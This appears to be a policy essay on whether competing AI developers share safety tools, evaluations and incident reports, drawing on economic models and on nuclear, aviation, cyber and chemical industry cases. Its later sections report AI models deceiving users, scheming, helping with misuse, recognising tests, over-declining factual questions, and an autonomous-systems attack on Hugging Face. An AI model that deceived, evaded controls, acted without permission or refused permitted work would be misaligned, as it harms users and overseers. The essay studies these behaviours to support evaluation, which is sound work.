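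A firm's payoff also depends on whether newcomers reduce what existing members get. Olson contrasts a high price, which companies can maintain only by limiting sales, with a benefit such as a tax cut, which more members can enjoy without taking anything from the rest. A codec and a testing harness both resemble the tax cut. Every new device that plays a codec, for example, makes it more useful. A reputation as the safest developer is more like the high price, because it loses its value once every competitor has it. The same companies might therefore welcome newcomers to a testing project but keep their best safeguards to themselves.

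Standards bodies usually offer an additional reward, the chance to collect royalties. Baron, Meniere and Pohlmann (2011), in *R&D coordination in standard setting organizations*, describe how companies that develop a standard are tempted both to free ride, because everyone can use the result, and to do too much, because a patent on an essential part brings in royalties. A royalty-free codec largely removes the second temptation, so AOMedia's members needed other reasons to contribute. One was influence over the design. A chip maker that helps write the specification can object to a feature that would be expensive to build into a chip, while a free rider has to accept whatever the others chose.

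Contributors may also learn more. Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, studied companies that pay employees to work on open-source software, which competitors can use for free. Those companies got up to 100% more productive value from the software than companies that used it without contributing, apparently because experienced users gave them feedback. Companies that contribute may also just be better at software. Nagle compared similar companies and followed them over time, but these methods can't rule that out. The 100% figure is the top of the range, but even a fraction of that gain could justify assigning a few engineers to a shared harness.

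Companies want different things from joint work. Zhao, Xia and Shaw (2011), in *What Motivates Firms to Contribute to Consortium-Based E-Business Standardization?*, analysed 232 companies in seven consortia. Technology vendors responded more to the expected benefits of the standard, while companies that only used the technology responded more to what they gained from taking part. How well the consortium was managed also affected how much members contributed, which suggests that K depends partly on who runs the project.

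None of this helps much if the benefit goes to people outside the group, because a consortium can get its members to count the benefits they give one another but gives them no reason to count benefits to outsiders. Suppose six developers would each capture 1% of the $200 million of harm averted by the hypothetical incident report. Together they would gain $12 million, plus the reporter's $1 million saving. The reporter's lost lead of $3 million costs the group nothing if the other members gain the same amount, so the remaining costs are $11 million for coordination and exposure. The group would gain $2 million overall, so an agreement that everyone reports could be just worthwhile. With three developers, the group would lose $4 million.

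### The best effort and the weakest effort

Free riding also depends on how separate efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, any builder can make up for another's laziness. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, its safety depends only on the highest one.

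*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares these arrangements. When the outcome depends on total effort, people contribute too little. The shortage is usually milder when the weakest effort decides the outcome, because nobody can rely on others to make up the difference. It is worse when only the best effort counts, because everyone can wait for someone else to succeed.

The benefit from harnesses depends mostly on the best one built, since one excellent harness can serve every developer. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to build it, and the project may depend on one company with an unusually large stake. Warnings about attacks add up, at least when each company sees different attackers. With release decisions, safety depends more on the least careful developer. Five developers can test carefully and still not prevent a disaster if a sixth releases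 a model that helps someone cause one.

Hirshleifer's milder result is only partly reassuring here. In Varian's version, identical companies facing a weakest-link problem choose the right amount of effort. When companies differ, the level of protection depends on the company with the least to gain relative to its costs, and the others have no reason to do more. Suppose one developer would put ten units of effort into release checks and another only four. In the model, the first also drops to four, because its extra six would achieve nothing.

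This gives a careful developer a selfish reason to give its tools away. If a free harness made checks easy enough for the second company to do eight units, protection would double and the first company would benefit too, which adds to R in the payoff test. But this only works if the careless company uses the tool, and a company that skips tests because it is in a hurry may ignore a free harness as readily as an expensive one.

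### Why companies withhold warnings

Research on computer security comes closest to the incident report. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that can share what they learn about preventing break-ins. Suppose each would spend $10 million a year alone, and half of what either spends also protects the other if it shares. When both share, each spends $6.7 million and gets another $3.3 million worth of protection from its partner's spending, so both are as safe as before.

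But the arrangement is unstable. If one company stops sharing while its partner continues, it needs to spend only $5 million, while the partner has to spend the full $10 million. The partner then has nothing to gain from sharing, and once it stops, both have to spend $10 million again. Sharing hurts the sharer indirectly, because the partner becomes safer, cuts its own spending and so has less to offer in return. Gordon and colleagues prove that if each company can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome without further incentives is that neither shares anything.

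Sharing still collapses in the model even though it leaves out leaks, embarrassment and rivalry, which makes A and L both zero. Gordon and colleagues note that a company might also gain customers when a rival suffers a break-in, which would give it another reason not to share.

Sharing doesn't necessarily make companies safer either. In one of their numerical examples, a company that receives help cuts its spending by about 8%, and its chance of a break-in rises by about 4%. The company is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. If most of the losses fell on the public, as they might with a dangerous AI model, the same decision could leave the public worse off.

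Their remedy is to charge each member for the losses the others suffer, and to pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses those others would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each company then has the same interest as the group. The organisers would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each company's risk. That is hard for stolen customer records and seems close to impossible for a disaster that no AI model has yet caused.

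*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. In the model, a company that shares details of its break-ins risks having them leak and drive customers away. But the information also makes its rival's product safer, which increases demand for it. The rival can then raise its price, which lets the first company raise its own. Some sharing can therefore be profitable, though companies never share everything, because leaks become too costly.

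In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies share more when they are larger and compete more closely. That could favor sharing in AI, where a few large developers sell similar products. But the effect comes from weaker price competition, which a competition authority is unlikely to welcome. It also depends on the assumption that a small initial amount of sharing helps the rival's appeal more than it does harm through leaks. If sharing reduced customers' confidence instead, neither company would share at all. AI developers also compete to release new models first, and higher prices do little to help a company that has fallen behind.

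Leaks are a danger. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws, of passing the company's information to outsiders, including potential competitors. As Gal-Or and Ghose recount, the company cut its ties with the centre. The $10 million exposure in the invented case may therefore depend as much on who receives the report as on what it contains.

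### The case that safety pays

The invented report loses the company money because the company captures only 1% of the benefit. Someone who thinks markets reward safety would dispute that figure, and it wouldn't need to be much higher for the company to break even. The company needs another $11 million. If it had $10 billion in annual sales and made 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar, it would need $37 million in additional sales, which is less than 0.4% of its revenue.

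Customers' trust could plausibly be worth that much. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that a customer backlash after a security breach in 2000 contributed to the eventual bankruptcy of Egghead.com, an online retailer. Gordon and colleagues cite research finding statistically significant falls in some companies' market value after security breaches. A bank choosing an AI model might pay more for one that has passed a respected test, so trust would raise R for joint evaluations. Its effect on incident reports is less clear, because a company that reports its own failures makes customers more likely to hear of them and react as Egghead's did. Trust could then raise L by more than R.

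Liability works mainly through F, because safer companies avoid damages. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that AI companies will discount catastrophic risks, since a catastrophe would bankrupt them whatever the court awarded. That limits the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a company worth $200 billion that causes $2 trillion of harm can still lose a tenth of the total. If courts reliably made the company in the invented case bear a tenth of the $200 million, reporting would avoid $20 million in damages and leave it $9 million ahead. But courts may not do this reliably, because victims would have to trace the harm to one model and prove their case. The company's own incident report could be their best evidence.

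Varian finds that when the weakest effort decides the outcome, making companies pay for failures isn't enough in general. Courts need to set a level of due care and hold a company liable only if it fell short. Such a rule would make a shared testing standard more valuable, because a company could point to the standard to show that it had been careful.

Insurers could also raise F by charging less to companies that use a common test. Thomas is doubtful, and notes that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million. Cyber insurers eventually reduced their customers' risks, but mostly by getting them to adopt old precautions such as installing software updates promptly. Judging by that record, insurers might persuade a careless developer to run a standard harness, but they probably wouldn't discover the next dangerous ability.

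Shared reputation also affects the payoff. If an accident at one developer frightened customers away from AI in general, or led to strict laws for every company, each developer would have reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. R would rise and A would fall. But if customers moved to a competitor, A would rise instead. Both could happen after the same accident, with businesses switching suppliers in the first month and legislators restricting the whole industry a year later. Some proposals would use the law to make companies share the consequences of one another's failures. Thomas describes a scheme in which companies join a private governing body in return for protection from lawsuits, and can all lose that protection if one member's failure causes the body to lose its licence.

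Thomas, however, points out that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were moving ahead without one, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Thomas is arguing for compulsory membership of an industry regulator, and so has reason to stress the failures of voluntary effort. Still, the decisions suggest that in those cases, at least, the companies expected delay to cost them more than customers, courts or insurers would repay. They are weaker evidence about sharing, because a company that can't spare an extra month for testing may still use a free harness that saves a week.

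Markets therefore seem likely to reward firms more for cheaper, more visible safety work, such as a recognised test, than for admitting flaws. This judgement draws largely on computer security, and AI customers may behave differently.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

If the payoff test is roughly right, developers will share harnesses widely before they share serious incident reports, even if no law requires them to share either. If several rivals regularly gave each other detailed reports of their costly failures, with no legal duty or protection, that would be strong evidence against the test. Warnings about outside attackers would be weaker evidence, because they reveal less about the sender's own mistakes.

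If Olson is right, large developers will pay for most of the shared tools, and smaller ones will use them without contributing much. Records of who writes the code and who funds the staff would show whether this happens. If small companies did most of the work, the chance to learn or gain influence would matter more than his account suggests.

A law that both penalises silence and protects reporters should produce many more useful reports than a law that does only one of these. If protection alone produces as many, fear of exposure was the main obstacle, and the invented figure of $10 million was, if anything, too low. If neither makes a difference, the obstacle is something else, perhaps that companies fail to notice their own incidents.

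If safety pays, we would expect insurers to give a substantial discount to developers that pass a common evaluation, and business customers to pay more for those developers' models. If developers also share a reputation, a widely reported accident at one would reduce sales at its closest rivals too. If those rivals instead gained sales and began to share less, that would be evidence against the argument from shared reputation.

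## Checking the forecast against industries that shared safety work

AOMedia's members shared a way of saving money, so their example can't show whether rivals will share work that mainly protects other people. Four other groups of companies have tried to do that. Nuclear plant operators inspect one another, airlines pool records of their mistakes, companies in many sectors exchange warnings about hackers, and American chemical makers wrote a joint safety code. If the payoff test is right, these schemes should work well only where something outside the companies rewards them for candour or punishes them for neglect.

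### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

One company's accident had hurt all of them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite research showing that electric utilities in general lost market value afterwards, and quote INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The remark comes from Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO that draws on more than a hundred interviews. The blogger Devanney points out that the federal Price-Anderson Act also made the operators in effect one another's insurers, because all of them would have to contribute if an accident cost more than the owner's insurance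 covered.

The fullest description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered them as a model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant, watching staff run it and handle simulated emergencies. About a third of the team worked for INPO permanently. The rest were on loan from the industry, and the peers who came for a single inspection could not work for the company being inspected. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. This work cost $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors.

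INPO graded every site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in a closed room, and an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The plants' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged less to insure the better plants. It also expected owners to belong to INPO or show how they would get equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever left.

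The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed INPO. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then severely criticised the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs because of INPO's attacks on the management.

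Plant performance improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell almost 90% from 1980 to 1995, by the industry's own count in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

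It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Still, for decades operators let outsiders look for problems that they could have kept private.

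### Aviation

An unusual run of major accidents led the American government and the aviation industry to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its members studied crashes to find common causes and agreed on remedies, which airlines committed to carry out. They aimed to cut the risk of a fatal accident by 80% in ten years. AeroSafety World (2007) put the reduction at 73% towards the end of that period. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the team, puts it at 83% over the full ten years.

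With fewer crashes to study, the team needed to learn from flights where nothing had gone badly wrong. In 2007 seven airlines agreed to pool their data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, or ASIAS, which now covers more than 220 operators. They contribute readings from aircraft recorders and reports in which pilots, mechanics and other employees describe their own mistakes. MITRE analyses the data, so an airline can learn that pilots often approach a certain runway too fast without finding out which competitor's pilots do it. People from industry and government also meet privately twice a year to discuss safety problems. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a year in which about 800 attended.

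Employees need some assurance that reporting a mistake won't end their careers. Under the voluntary programmes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't punish honest errors that employees report promptly, though this leniency doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. Airlines therefore have legal protection when they admit a problem, but the FAA still licenses them and can ground them if they ignore it.

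The results look excellent. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). That figure predates January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed all 64 people aboard an airliner.

The pooled data cannot explain most of the early success, because ASIAS began just as the team's first ten years were ending. Some improvement was likely anyway after an unusually bad run of crashes, and flying had been getting safer for decades. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The accident rate per flight therefore fell by more than 95% before the team existed. In a review of aviation's lessons for road safety, NHTSA (2016), the US highway safety agency, credits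 new aircraft as well as the team's work. The strongest evidence from aviation is that rivals will, with protection, hand over detailed records of their own errors, which are the hardest thing to share under the payoff test.

Airlines also have a commercial reason that AI developers may lack. The people who die in a plane crash are mostly the airline's own customers, and other customers can refuse to fly. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly.

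### Cybersecurity

In 1998 the White House asked American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and banks opened theirs the following year. No single disaster had prompted the request. A member that spots an attack, such as a fake invoice carrying a virus, can tell the centre, which removes the member's name and warns the others. Members generally don't have to report anything. Gordon and colleagues had these centres in mind when they built their model, in which each company prefers to receive warnings and send none.

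Outsiders can seldom check whether members behave that way, because the centres keep their traffic private, but a related government scheme gives a rough idea. In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over threat information they share under certain rules, and the Department of Homeland Security set up an automatic exchange for it. By June 2018 about 190 companies and other organisations outside the federal government were receiving warnings from the exchange, but only six were contributing any, according to the news site Nextgov.

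Six probably understates how much sharing went on. One contributor can pass on warnings from many companies, and security staff often phone people they trust instead of using an official system. But the gap between 190 and six is very wide, which fits the earlier prediction that protecting those who report would not be enough without a penalty for silence.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The main American trade association had responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours.

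The code required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each member assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". As of King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

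King and Lenox compared 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. American plants must report their releases of many toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year, and gave a poor score to plants that released more. They used this to test whether members' records improved faster than other companies'.

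Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but members kept improving at about the same pace as before. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The results give no sign that membership helped, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

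Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that companies choose whether to join. If the companies that found pollution hardest to reduce were also the most eager to join, the programme would look less effective than it was. They also distrusted the production figures used in the earlier study. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might write 8 or 80.

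Their own method was to look for plants that had become members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. If political pressure in New Jersey pushes a company into the programme, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, though nothing in Louisiana has changed. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of cuts.

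The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives only 0.66 accidents. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates show a benefit. The payoff test offers a possible explanation, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may have followed the parts of the code that benefited them and neglected the rest.

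Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied how 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the programme, then fell to almost nothing. The improvement came mainly after accidents at member companies, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members'. Barnett and King think that plant tours and quick, open communication reassured people.

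This result counts against the hope that shared blame will make AI developers careful. The chemical companies escaped much of the blame without cutting pollution any faster than their competitors. An AI safety body could likewise shield its members from blame by publishing reassuring reports, which would give them less reason to spend money on safety.

From 2005, the association required its members to hire outside certifiers. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents. These results should worry the AI companies that have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, because an audit may confirm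 that a company has a safety procedure without changing how much risk it takes.

### What made the difference

Shared blame seems to do more to start cooperation than to make it work. Nash finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Nuclear operators and chemical companies both fitted that description, but they differed in what happened to a member that did badly.

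| Industry | Shared blame | Pressure on weak members | Protection for candour | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strong after Three Mile Island | Peers, insurer and regulator | Grades stay private | 26 licensed operators in about 2010 |
| Aviation | Strong, because passengers can stay away | A regulator that can ground airlines | Leniency for honest mistakes | More than 220 operators |
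| Cybersecurity | Usually weak | Little | Protection from some lawsuits since 2015 | Many companies, which come and go |
| Chemicals, before 2002 | Strong after Bhopal | Mostly persuasion | Members assessed themselves | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | No comparable disaster yet | Voluntary commitments, with SAFA still at the planning stage | Private warnings through the FMF | A few leaders, with outsiders able to enter |

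The threat of a penalty can be enough. By 2000 INPO had shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice, according to King and Lenox, but every operator knew that it could. Aviation suggests that a small membership matters less than it seems to. Chief executives can embarrass one another more easily in a group of 26, but pooling flight data has worked with more than 200 operators because protection and a regulator can partly replace peer pressure.

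There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, few enough for their chief executives to fit round a table. An accident at one would probably bring blame on the others, since many people who use chatbots could not explain how one company's safety testing differs from another's. But no AI accident has yet frightened the public as Three Mile Island or Bhopal did, and until one does, developers may not feel that their fortunes depend on one another's safety. Before Three Mile Island in 1979, according to Rees, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself".

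Penalties are mostly missing in AI. Congress has not created an AI regulator with the NRC's power to inspect and shut down, and no mutual insurer charges developers more for a bad grade. SAFA could grade its members, but without such a regulator or insurer, a poor grade might lead only to an uncomfortable meeting. Developers also have nothing like the airlines' leniency toward people who report mistakes, which supports the forecast that they will keep their worst failures private.

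Competition also makes peer inspection harder. King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities, so one utility lost little by helping another. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, partly because inspectors might see a rival's confidential technology. Frontier AI developers have at least as much confidential technology to protect. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic's systems for two weeks could hardly avoid learning something valuable to OpenAI. Independent analysts like MITRE would suit AI better than inspectors from competitors.

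The biggest difference is that nobody needs permission to join the AI industry. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence and years of construction, so the existing operators and the regulator have plenty of warning. An AI company with no ties to SAFA can train a capable model and publish its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Many of the strongest of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American insurer or regulator would struggle to influence. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Even if membership were compulsory, as it is for American brokerages under their regulator FINRA, a developer outside the country would not have to join.

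Members could still suffer for an outsider's mistake. If someone used a foreign open-weight model to attack a hospital, frightened customers and legislators might blame the whole industry, but SAFA could not penalize the model's developer with a lower grade or question its executives.

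## Deciding whether to share testing tools and evaluations

A developer can download a free test harness without joining SAFA, and sharing between AI companies has gone furthest with harnesses. The payoff test predicted this. It also predicted that companies would become more guarded as what they shared came closer to their secrets, and so far they have. Rivals mostly haven't worked together to build the tools, although AOMedia's example would suggest otherwise.

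### Test harnesses

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote the testing harness Inspect with British taxpayers' money and released it in 2024. According to the institute's *Inspect*, the software has ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations with it and having another model grade the answers. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), which uses the institute's former name, lists frontier developers among the intended users and says the institute made the code open to build trust and encourage people to take part. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

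*inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a version from September, still lists the institute as its author. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, now hosts the project. Users don't have to tell either organisation, so nobody has a complete list of the companies that run Inspect. Anthropic built its testing tool, Petri, on Inspect, and the public collection of Inspect tests includes some that Google DeepMind designed. OpenAI published a separate harness, Evals, in 2023.

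That public collection, Inspect Evals, has also changed hands. The institute, the British charity Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute contributed to it at the start, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* announces that only people it has approved in advance may change the code. Others can report a fault, with supporting logs, or list their own tests in a public register. Someone still has to check contributions to free tools, and that work falls on the maintainer, not on the companies that use the tests.

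Cisco refused to rely on VP9, although the code was free, because Google controlled it. That objection is weaker for a testing harness such as Inspect. A chip maker that disliked a change to VP9 still had to adopt it, because its chips had to play the same video as everyone else's, but a developer that dislikes a change to Inspect can keep running its tests on the old version. It loses only the ability to compare its scores with other people's.

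Comparison matters more once outsiders rely on the scores, which is probably why Anthropic gave Petri away. Petri automates part of a safety evaluation. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to check whether a model will hide a mistake from its user. An auditor model then invents the situation and plays the user, the tested model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Before launching Petri in October 2025, Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models and found that some of the models deceived people or helped with harmful requests.

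Anthropic paid for Petri through its fellowship programme and released it under the MIT licence. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, explaining that it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Google had given up sole control of its codec for much the same reason. But Google's rivals contributed their own codecs and took seats on a joint steering committee, whereas Anthropic's rivals do not run Meridian Labs.

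It is less certain whether those rivals will use it. The UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests for models that might sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions that Anthropic had already used it in a collaboration with OpenAI. That shows Anthropic ran Petri on OpenAI's models, but not that OpenAI relies on the tool before releasing a new model.

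### Why published tests wear out

Unlike AV1, which becomes more useful as more televisions can play it, test content usually becomes less useful as more people see it, because developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published tests. In 2023, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the collection out of its published results.

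Suppose a model could answer 40% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them before. If it has memorised the answers to 30, it will get those right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this error is at least on the side of caution, since the developer will think the model more dangerous than it is. But on a test of good behaviour, such as refusing to help a stalker, the higher score makes the model look safer than it is, because it may still help with requests whose approved responses it hasn't memorised.

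Sharing a secret test more widely also makes a leak more likely. If each company holding the test has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, a single holder will probably keep it secret for decades, but with 20 holders the chance of a leak within a year is about 33%. If the questions are about growing a virus, a leak could cause harm as well as spoil the test. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI partly avoided this problem by publishing a test of weapons-related knowledge without its most sensitive questions. Such a test can give a warning, but it can't show whether a model would help with the steps left out.

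A test can also become unreliable if a model recognises that it is being tested, even if it has never seen that test before. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. Version 3.0, four months later, came with an add-on that runs a test with the same instructions and surrounding software as a real product. Whoever maintains a safety test has to keep funding new material, whereas AOMedia could leave the AV1 specification alone after finishing it in 2018, because videos don't change in response to a decoder.

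MLCommons, an industry group best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, is the closest thing to AOMedia in AI safety testing. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, came from a working group that included academics as well as staff from Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. MLCommons gives out practice prompts but keeps about 12,000 others hidden for official grading. It uses a group of specially trained models to check whether each answer breaks the rules.

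The grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons derived from smaller models with good safety records. If the reference gave 240 bad answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts, a model that gave between 120 and 360 would be "good", one that gave fewer than 120 would be "very good", and one that gave more than 720 would be "poor". The top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit of one bad answer in a thousand, or 12 of the 12,000, and no model earned it at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o was "good".

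So rivals can agree on a common safety test and on a neutral body to hold the questions. But the test they agreed on, AILuminate, covers the hazards of ordinary chatbots, which a bank or a school might ask about before buying one. It sends a model one written prompt at a time, so it reveals little about whether an AI agent would break into a network or evade its developer's controls. Frontier developers' private tests focus on those dangers, and customers have less reason to pay for a grade on them.

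### Testing each other's models

Two companies can compare their models without exchanging test content if each runs its own tests on the other's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests. They published the results together on 27 August.

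OpenAI's tests covered four areas. In one set of tests, users tried to trick a model into revealing a secret password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On scheming, or covertly working against instructions, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. The models differed most on factual questions asked without access to web search. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, while o3 nearly always answered and gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

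Anthropic tested the models for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. None of them seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The factual questions also show why it matters who sets the scoring rule. Suppose a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bold one declines four and gets 48 right and 48 wrong. The bold model scores much better if the examiner counts right answers and much worse if the examiner counts mistakes. A company that controlled the only accepted test might sincerely prefer the rule that favored its own model.

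Grading can also favour one company by accident. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord who despised several groups of people asked what to tell would-be tenants. The automatic grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria that apply to every applicant. OpenAI checked the results by hand, found many such errors and admitted that they were more common for the two Claude models. It deserves credit for that, but a customer who saw only the raw scores would have misjudged a competitor's models.

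Under the payoff test, the exercise involved little lost lead and little exposure for either company. The models were already public, so neither side had to reveal anything about its next one. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so it could answer several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to the newer model's improvements.

The exchange also benefited the labs by widening the range of tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument that no single team can think of all the worthwhile tests, and OpenAI found it useful to see its models in situations it would not have tried. Even so, Anthropic expected joint tests to remain rare, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, and there seems to have been no second exchange of this kind. OpenAI thought common testing software and standards would make future rounds easier, but it looked to independent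 evaluators for these, naming the American and British government institutes, and did not propose a consortium of developers.

### Letting outsiders in

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. It argues that such testing could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

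One response is to examine the company as well as the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did this for several developers at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It combined its own tests with information from the companies to judge whether their internal AI agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had a new model to release.

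The Hugging Face attack pushed companies further. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic moved first and had begun to give a METR team this access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees got company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

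OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

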